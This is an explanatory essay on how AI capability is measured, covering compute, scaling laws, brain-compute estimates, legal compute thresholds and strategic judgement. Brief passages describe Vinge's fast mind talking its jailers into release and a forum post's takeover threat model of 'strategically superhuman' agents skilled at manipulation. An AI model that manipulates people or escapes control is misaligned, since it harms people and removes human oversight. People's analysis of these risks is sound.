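# Measuring AI capability by computation, central decision-making or general intelligence, and what "superhuman" means

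## What the question is and where its terms come from

An AI system can far exceed people at one kind of mental work and be useless at another, so whether it is "superhuman" depends on the ability being measured. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997, for example, performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). If each of the roughly six billion people then alive had done one sum every second, the machine would have been about 250 times as fast as all of them together. The US government had ordered a computer twice as fast as the 1997 machine, for $94 million, to help test and develop its nuclear weapons. Officials chose that computer's purpose and price, and its speed had no bearing on whether they chose well.

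Measuring AI capability by computation means measuring how much calculation a system can do, and how fast. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Researchers use "compute" for the total that goes into training or running a system. Much of the appeal is that anyone can count operations without first settling what intelligence is. It is less clear whether the count is informative about intelligence. The British computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) objected to Bostrom that recognising patterns depends on good indexing and retrieval from memory. Engineers can always add speed by running more processors in parallel, and Wilks found it hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence.

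Central decision-making means choosing aims, weighing options, committing resources and revising the plan for a whole enterprise, as distinct from carrying out its parts. The question is whether the enterprise would go better with the AI system in charge. That depends largely on the system's strategic judgement, its ability to tell good options from bad ones before anyone knows the outcome. The mathematician I. J. Good (1962), a colleague of Alan Turing, imagined machines close to this role, which he called "futuristic oracles". He thought that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict.

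General intelligence concerns how many different things a system can do, or how readily it can learn new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel describe it as the ability to use information to pursue many different goals in many different environments. In their example of its absence, a self-driving car with a chessboard in clear view of its camera cannot offer a legal move, and the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall.

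### From "ultraintelligent" to "superintelligence"

The standard vocabulary mostly does not distinguish between these measures. It starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is very demanding, since a machine that beat every chemist at chemistry but lost to a competent novelist at writing novels would not meet it.

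Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. But a machine that excelled only at designing machines would start the same process, even though it wouldn't meet Good's definition, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity. It is easy to confuse these two standards when talking about "superhuman" AI.

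Good drew finer distinctions when he wrote about the computers of his own day. In chess, he wrote, the machine was faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but the human player had more imagination. He then weakened this contrast by arguing that many ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, so a machine running through routines might look imaginative even to its programmer. On memory, he came close to the point Wilks made half a century later. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. A machine of the 1960s could already store that many, but the hard part was finding the right one at the right moment.

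The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to popularize the term "superhuman intelligence" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to create it within thirty years, whether through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. He gave no test for telling when it had arrived, and he thought little of written intelligence tests as a measure, because a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any of them.

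Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity" from "strong superhumanity". Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running faster. He pictured a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and who over years of his own time works out how to talk them into letting him go. Strong superhumanity is more than faster thinking, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it is. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He evidently thought not. If he was right, computation alone is not enough to rank minds, because a dog's mind could use a great deal of it and still lack human insight.

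Most later writers quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In 1998 he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and the fields he listed were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the term to any intellect that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version replaces the comparison with the best brains by one with "humans", and it drops the list of fields, including general wisdom, the item closest to central decision-making.

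The book also divides superintelligence by the way in which it outdoes people:

- A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. This is the wording of Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, and it matches Vinge's weak superhumanity.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Today's companies still fail to qualify, though a far better organised successor might.
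- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, put it in the same wiki.

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, uses the task of finding a fact on the internet to compare increases in speed, number of people and quality. One person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the work. Quality is the form of superintelligence that people find most interesting, but nobody has a unit for it, and it isn't obvious what multiplying it by ten would mean.

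Bostrom thought the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can take on immediately, but have the same "indirect reach", since each could eventually bring about the others. This seems right only for minds that can already design other minds, which a sped-up dog could not do.

Later usage is looser and sometimes contradictory. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Superintelligence*, by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, first defines superintelligence as "a being with superhuman intelligence", but Vinge had left "superhuman intelligence" undefined. The entry uses "strong superintelligence" for a mind whose architecture differs from the human brain's, whereas Bostrom used the term in 2014 for a system vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity, and neither sense is Vinge's. The newsletter post *Superhuman?* criticizes the term "artificial general intelligence"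 (AGI) because it can mean anything from a "superhuman machine god" to a machine that does any task better than a human. "Superhuman" has a definite meaning only when the speaker specifies the humans being compared, the task and the conditions.

### Hall's scheme, and two senses of "para-human"

In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall proposed a set of Greek prefixes to replace "superhuman", which he thought carried too many irrelevant associations, such as Kryptonite.

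| Term | Sense of the prefix | What Hall means by it | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | under | Not quite as smart as people, and subject to their rule | Below human |
| Diahuman | across | The phase in which AI abilities are crossing the human range | Mixed |
| Parahuman | alongside | Designed to work with people, using theories of how people work | Any |
| Allohuman | other | Has senses, motives or ways of communicating unlike ours | Any |
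| Epihuman | just above | Just beyond the individual human range | A thousand very bright people on one project |
| Hyperhuman | over | A thousand epihuman AIs, tightly integrated | The human race as a whole |

Four of the six terms mark stages. "Parahuman", one of the other two, names a role. Hall formed it on the model of "paralegal", and his examples are sociable robots and an AI teacher that tracks how each student is absorbing the material. An advertising system that can gain a customer's trust without deserving it would also be parahuman. Hall says explicitly that the word does not imply any particular level of intellectual ability. He counts people as fairly strongly parahuman because so many of our innate skills are for dealing with each other.

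Hall describes an epihuman AI as either a thousand bright people or one bright person with a thousand times as long to think, and he treats the two descriptions as interchangeable. Bostrom would call the first a collective form and the second a speed form. An epihuman AI could take a college course, homework included, in ten minutes, but it would still have to choose well what to think about. Hall reckons that it could earn $100 million a year or more as a consultant and entrepreneur, or improve itself about as fast as the AI research field was then improving AI, but it could not do both full time. He compares this to the choice any business faces about reinvesting its capital.

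"Diahuman" is the term that comes closest to describing the uneven abilities of actual AI systems. Hall thought "human-equivalent" was misleading because chess programs were already above the human range, while machine reading and writing were still below it. Machines have since improved greatly at reading and writing, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel now list absorbing vast amounts of text among the things machines do better than people, but AI abilities remain uneven.

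With a hyphen, "para-human" can name this profile, in which AI is beside humans rather than above them, stronger in some domains and weaker in others. Unlike Hall's "diahuman", which describes a phase of crossing and so implies an arrival on the far side, "para-human" implies nothing about how long this pattern will last. The nearest term in recent philosophy is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence", which adds that the mixture can occur within a single domain, with superhuman insight alongside errors that few humans would make.

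Neither sense of "parahuman" is well established, and the word has other uses. In *On Ariel's Ecology*, Angela Last interviews the literary scholar Monique Allewaert about Allewaert's book on the colonial American tropics. Allewaert uses "parahuman" for a mode of existence "beside the human", which she compares to an offshoot on the evolutionary tree that cannot turn back into its ancestor. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to humanlike responses from language models. In some fantasy and role-playing games it is close to a synonym for "superhuman", the term it would be useful to contrast it with. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* uses the confusingly similar "par-human" to mean roughly on a level with people at some task.

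### Benchmarks, human baselines and Moravec's paradox

A claim that a system is stronger than people in some domain requires a comparison, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same tasks.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is a well-known case. Research groups competed each year to have their programs recognise what the pictures showed. People label an image correctly 95% of the time on average, according to Naked Capitalism's *What Is Artificial Intelligence* (2017), while the winning system managed 72% in 2010 and 96% in 2015. The 2015 winner was therefore slightly more accurate than people on these pictures under this scoring rule, which is a much narrower claim than "machines now see better than we do". Bostrom used "human baseline" more broadly in 2014, for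 a level of general intellectual ability that a machine might one day reach, but there is no agreed set of tasks for measuring that level.

Good had already noticed one way a benchmark can mislead. A chess computer might sometimes beat a grandmaster merely by using a memorised opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings nearly worthless. The general principles of chess stay the same, so a player who understands the game is at little disadvantage.

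People also tend to revise their opinion of a benchmark once a machine has passed it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the view that an observer from 1995 would call today's systems humanlike in intelligence, or even superhuman. Such revisions can be read as unfairly changing the standard, but they can also reflect honest learning. Many people took mastery of chess as a sign of broad intelligence because in humans it seemed to go with other abilities, but chess programs mastered the game without having those abilities.

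Moravec's paradox helps explain why such guesses go wrong. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was very hard. He argued that seeing and moving rest on hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so they feel effortless and we don't notice how much processing they take. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it slowly and badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly contrast our slow, attention-consuming arithmetic with the extremely complex processing needed to pick out objects in a cluttered scene.

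The paradox is a rule of thumb about which abilities machines acquire early, and its predictions can stop holding. On ImageNet, a test of vision, machines went from far behind people to slightly ahead in five years, though labelling a photograph is much easier than finding one's way around a kitchen. Even so, how hard a task is for people remains a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Strategic judgement could therefore come early or late. People find it hard, as they find chess hard, which might mean that machines will get it early. But much of it may rest on a feel for other people and for situations, acquired with as little conscious effort as sight, in which case it could come late.

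## Measuring capability by computation

Computation can be measured as a rate or a total. The rate is the number of operations a machine performs each second, written FLOP/s. The total is the number of operations it took to train a model, which is what people usually mean when they say one model used more compute than another. Heim and Koessler (2024) connect the two with an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100, a chip many companies have used for AI, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, or 190 billion billion.

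AI developers often keep the total secret, but anyone who knows how big a model is and how much text it learned from can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

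Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. About 33,000 A100s running at full speed could do this in a week, but in practice they would need longer because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Using the finished model takes much less computation, about 140 billion FLOP per token, because it involves only the two prediction steps.

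*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly fifty times the total in the example. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

### Placing the brain on the same scale

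Several people have estimated how many operations per second would match a human brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second.

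Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate way of measuring Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

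Moravec also estimated that people could carry out a computer's instructions themselves at a rate of less than one a second. A person therefore has two ratings, which differ by a factor of more than 10^14. The 1997 supercomputer in Bostrom's comparison was about 250 times as fast as all of humanity on the lower rating, but had less than a sixtieth of the power of one brain on the higher rating.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a more thorough attempt. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

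- The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, and scales up from it, as Moravec did.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy budget. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and this puts a ceiling on how much computing a brain can do with the energy it has.
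- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around the brain. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

He gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggested that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough. Overall, he thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at less than 10%. He stressed that these were rough calculations and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

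One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that AI uses, which matches Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^21 operations a second. The table also includes Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimate, which Grace (2015) reports, for simulating the brain as a network of individually firing neurons.

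| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | Brains that Colossus 2 would match |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of the mechanistic range | 10^13 | 150 million |
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 15 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 1.5 million |
| Carlsmith, high end of the mechanistic range | 10^17 | 15,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10^18 | 1,500 |
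| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10^21 | 1.5 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, but under all of them the data centre has enough raw speed to match at least one brain.

### Why matching the number does not give the ability

Carlsmith's figures are for how much computation would be enough with the right software, which he warned may be very hard to create. They don't show that Colossus 2 can do the work of 1.5 million people.

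The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much this condition matters. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, the worm's nervous system would need about 300,000 instructions a second, fewer than the original Macintosh of 1984 could do. Moravec thought this rate was probably too low for simulating actual neurons, but one modern chip could easily do a million times as much. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, evidently because nobody knew enough about what to compute.

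A computer also needs enough memory, and must move information fast enough, to keep all its processors busy. Carlsmith assumed it would do both, but in practice these often limit a computer before processor speed does. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of all the connections, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

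Training also takes computation, which the brain estimates don't include. ResNet-152, an image-recognition program, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as many.

The brain estimates also don't give a sensible way to compare a person's finished work with a model's. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. At Carlsmith's central figure, a brain performs that many operations in under two seconds. A person takes far longer to write a long article, so either the brain spends most of its operations on other things, or an operation in a brain isn't equivalent to one in a language model. In either case, the operation counts don't help in judging whose article is better.

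### Why compute predicts capability at all

Despite these problems, compute has been a good predictor of how capable language models are, because of regularities called scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its "loss" measures how far off its predictions are. When developers increase the parameters, training text and compute together in the right proportions, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* summarises the version that OpenAI found in 2020, in which ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% (the loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute). Each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

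A lower loss matters mainly because it brings other abilities with it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that text on the internet is largely a product of human thinking, such as political argument and mathematical reasoning, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling what this thinking produces. The improvement carries over to tasks such as summarising and answering questions, but less smoothly than the loss falls. Heim and Koessler point out that particular abilities can appear to improve in jumps, and that on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

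The improvement also requires large increases in compute. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was noticeably better than the last, but people would usually expect at least that much improvement from 70 times the resources.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It calculated compute as 6ND and controlled for each model's release date and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

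Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Among models from the same developer, even after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

These results are compatible. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, a difference large enough to outweigh all others. When two models use similar amounts of compute, the totals are little help in predicting which will do better.

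### Better algorithms and better data

The link between compute and capability also changes over time, because developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which estimated that every 8.4 months developers needed only half as much compute to match earlier results, a 2.7-fold improvement each year. The true halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months (the study's 95% confidence interval).

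*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares a similar estimate with two others, of about three and four times a year, but argues that the three only seem to agree, because they describe different things. The figure of three times a year, for example, comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025) and concerns the computation needed to run models rather than to train them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a still higher figure.

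Part of the problem is a lack of data. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and models soon get nearly full marks on any given benchmark, which makes it useless for tracking long-term trends. The estimates may also combine different things. Epoch AI argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better training data. One technique, distillation, uses the output of a large model to train a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took only 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

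The size of the gain from a better algorithm can also depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the improvement in efficiency to a single change, from an older kind of network called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. In its experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at larger scales, a developer who trains bigger models will appear to have found better algorithms when it is only getting more out of an old one. That is far from certain, because the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scales the paper draws conclusions about.

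Compute totals from different years are not directly comparable, because the capability gained per FLOP rises over time, at a rate nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

### Compute spent while answering

Inference compute is the compute a model uses while working on a task, rather than while learning. It became much more important in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The model did better on a hard mathematics test the more it reasoned.

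Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, roughly estimates that ten times the inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times the compute in pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text. For quick estimates, he suggests counting each factor of ten in inference compute as 0.7 of a factor of ten in pre-training compute. A model given 10,000 times the inference compute would then perform like one with about 600 times the pre-training compute. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute doesn't help, though developers have been raising these plateaus quickly.

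Models learn to use long reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* reports that, on a set of hard mathematics problems, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points to a model's score when the length of reasoning was fixed. It also taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points but made each use cost 30 times as much. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute typically has to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

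Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions that figure, which rests mainly on the slopes of two lines in a chart that OpenAI published without numbers on the horizontal axis. Methods have probably improved since then, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) adds that some of the growth in spending comes from models taking on larger tasks, which would also take a person longer.

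Even with these corrections, training compute is no longer enough to show how capable a model is. The newsletter Transformer reports, from Epoch's estimates, that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, but GPT-5 was the stronger model. The same model can also be weak or strong depending on how long its user pays for it to think.

Extra thinking helps with some tasks far more than others. Ord expects it to help most when solutions can be checked objectively, as in certain kinds of mathematics and programming, and when the task takes people a long time. Choosing between plans for a company or a country takes people a long time, but they can rarely check objectively whether they chose correctly.

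### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use training compute to pick out the models that need supervision. Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The model in the earlier example falls just below the threshold, but would exceed it if trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

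In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. His successor rescinded the order, but California adopted the same figure in a law that took effect in January 2026. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that the California law also uses a company's revenue as a criterion.

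Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds without claiming that compute is a good measure of danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and all of these correlations are imperfect. Their case is that compute makes a practical first filter:

- A company can estimate it before training starts, so precautions can apply in time.
- Outsiders, such as the firms that rent out the chips, can verify it without learning trade secrets.
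- It is hard to cheat. A developer might arrange for a model to score badly on a particular benchmark, but cutting the compute generally makes the model worse.
- It spares small firms, since by their 2024 estimate a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

Models that cross the threshold should then undergo proper tests, and the results should determine which safeguards a company needs. The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way, placing extra duties on those with 45 million or more monthly users.

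*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the thresholds are likely to fail. No government has explained why the thresholds should be 10^25 or 10^26. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models far below either figure. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM (176 billion).

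The comparison of small and large models is weaker than it looks, because it is based on parameters, while the scaling laws are about compute. A small model trained on a lot of text may take as much compute as a much larger one. By the 6ND rule, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes as much compute as one with 176 billion parameters and about 680 billion tokens.

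Inference compute is a more serious problem for the thresholds. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, far below either threshold, runs 10,000 times as long as usual and performs like one trained with 10^27. Regulators could count inference compute as well, but then whether a model crossed a threshold would depend on how people used it. A company could also use distillation, in which a large model helps train a nearly equally capable one, to stay under 10^25. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this workaround may fail in the EU, where Article 51(1)(a) also allows regulators to classify models by benchmarks and other indicators.

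Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the thresholds' purpose. A first filter can be crude if better tests follow. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. GPT-5 is an exception, but this matters little for a filter as long as the model is still above the threshold.

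A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. Hooker instead proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and using it together with an index based on several measures. A percentile is a sensible way to monitor the few leading developers. But if regulators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, the threshold would move in the wrong direction, rising as the biggest models grew while better algorithms kept lowering the compute that the ability requires.

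Both sides agree that compute is a crude guide to what a model can do. It is probably good enough for deciding which models to examine, provided that someone then examines them, but it isn't good enough for declaring a model superhuman.

### What more computation buys

A compute figure is informative about a system's resources, speed and volume of work, all of which can matter a great deal. Hall calculates that a human-level AI running a thousand times as fast as a person could read an average book in one second and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. If every copy had to think 100 times as long about each task, they could take on only 1% as many tasks. Planners can do this sort of arithmetic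 fairly reliably, but Hall's calculation assumes a system already at human level, and the same speedup would also make a system with poor judgement produce mistakes a thousand times as fast.

Extra computation can sometimes improve the judgement itself. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo Zero, used a network to suggest moves in the board game and estimate the chance of winning. A search procedure consulted the network thousands of times to look ahead, and found better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process over about five million games. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program's estimates could always be checked against a definite result. Officials deciding whether to spend $94 million on a supercomputer have no such rule to determine whether they chose well. They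 could use a computer to compare far more plans than any committee could, but if they score the plans by the wrong criteria, a longer search will only find a plan that meets those criteria better.

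## Measuring capability by central decision-making

Setting the criteria for comparing plans is one of the seven steps of central decision-making. The table illustrates the steps with an imaginary firm that sells booking software to hotels.

| Step | What it involves | In the hotel-software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model the situation | Working out what is going on and what affects what | Noticing that hotels can now have AI write their booking software |
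| Set aims | Deciding what counts as success, and over what period | Choosing between profit this year and survival in ten |
| Generate options | Thinking of plans | Cutting prices, selling to hospitals instead, closing down |
| Judge the options | Telling good plans from bad ones before the outcome is known | Deciding that hospitals are the better bet |
| Commit resources | Spending money and effort that the firm can't get back | Putting $10 million into a hospital product |
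| Delegate | Giving others parts of the work, and enough information to do it | Telling the engineers what hospitals need |
| Revise | Noticing that a plan is failing and changing it | Stopping after $3 million because no hospital is buying |

Strategic judgement is the fourth step. A tester could measure central decision-making as a whole by putting different people or AI systems in charge of similar enterprises with the same resources and seeing which enterprises did best. This would be slow and expensive, and luck would greatly affect the results.

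### Why excellent parts can make a badly run firm

Suppose machines do the firm's forecasting, coding and accounting, all better than any person. Each quarter, the managers ask the forecasting system which new feature would raise next quarter's sales the most. It answers correctly, the coding system builds the feature in a day, and the accounting system confirms that it came in under budget. This goes on for two years, while the firm spends its $10 million reserve advertising the new features. Then the hotels start to leave, because the same kind of coding system lets them write their own booking software.

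No machine made a mistake, but the managers never asked whether hotels would still be buying booking software in two years, and no machine had the job of choosing the questions. The parts can also work against each other. If the accounting system had recommended closing the department that visits hotels, the accounts would have shown a saving of $1 million a year, but not the loss of the firm's best chance to learn about the hotels' plans in time.

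One could reply that the forecasting system was too narrow. If it could predict the results of any plan ten years ahead, the chief executive would only need to pick the plan with the best results. Someone would still have to think of the plans and decide which results are best, but much less would depend on judgement. Forecasts that good may be impossible, though, even for machines.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that greater intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Advanced weather models easily beat simple ones at forecasting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until no model does better than a simple rule of thumb. Companies and countries are also hard to predict, because they depend on how many people react to each other. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to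 have its greatest advantage in work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a bridge design, which engineers can test before construction. They doubt that a firm consisting entirely of AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers.

Long-term strategy is hard to train partly because a reinforcement learning system that gets its reward only at the end of a long task learns little if most attempts fail along the way. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts get through 100 steps. Unlike a chess program, a company can't go back to an earlier position and try something else.

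Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and developers have since found ways to train models on much longer tasks. Their argument about unpredictability doesn't depend on the training method, but it doesn't rule out a small advantage in judgement, which could be worth a lot. Suppose a firm makes ten big decisions, and each right one makes it 20% larger and each wrong one 15% smaller. The firm grows by 10% overall if five decisions are right, and by 56% if six are.

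Such an advantage would be hard to detect. A tester would have to observe nearly 200 separate decisions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing, by the usual statistical standard, an executive who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. Few executives make that many big decisions in a career.

### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, proposes treating this kind of ability as the main danger sign. Its author asks at what point humanity would have "lost the game" to AI agents (systems that act on their own in pursuit of goals). The usual milestones, such as AGI and superintelligence, are of little help because people designed them to leave open which abilities matter. The post suggests watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are "better than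 the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". Among people, the skills involved are typical of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. At present they include at least:

- modelling and predicting the world across some broad domain, and especially predicting people, both individually and in groups
- social skills, such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions
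- making robust plans and acquiring resources over a period of years, and adjusting the plans as the situation changes.

These cover most of the seven steps, but not the choice of aims, which the author treats as a separate question. Building such an agent would be safe only if its goals were compatible with human interests, or if people could work out its capabilities and enforce limits on it. If neither condition were met, people might not die immediately, but from then on they would be "more like pawns than players".

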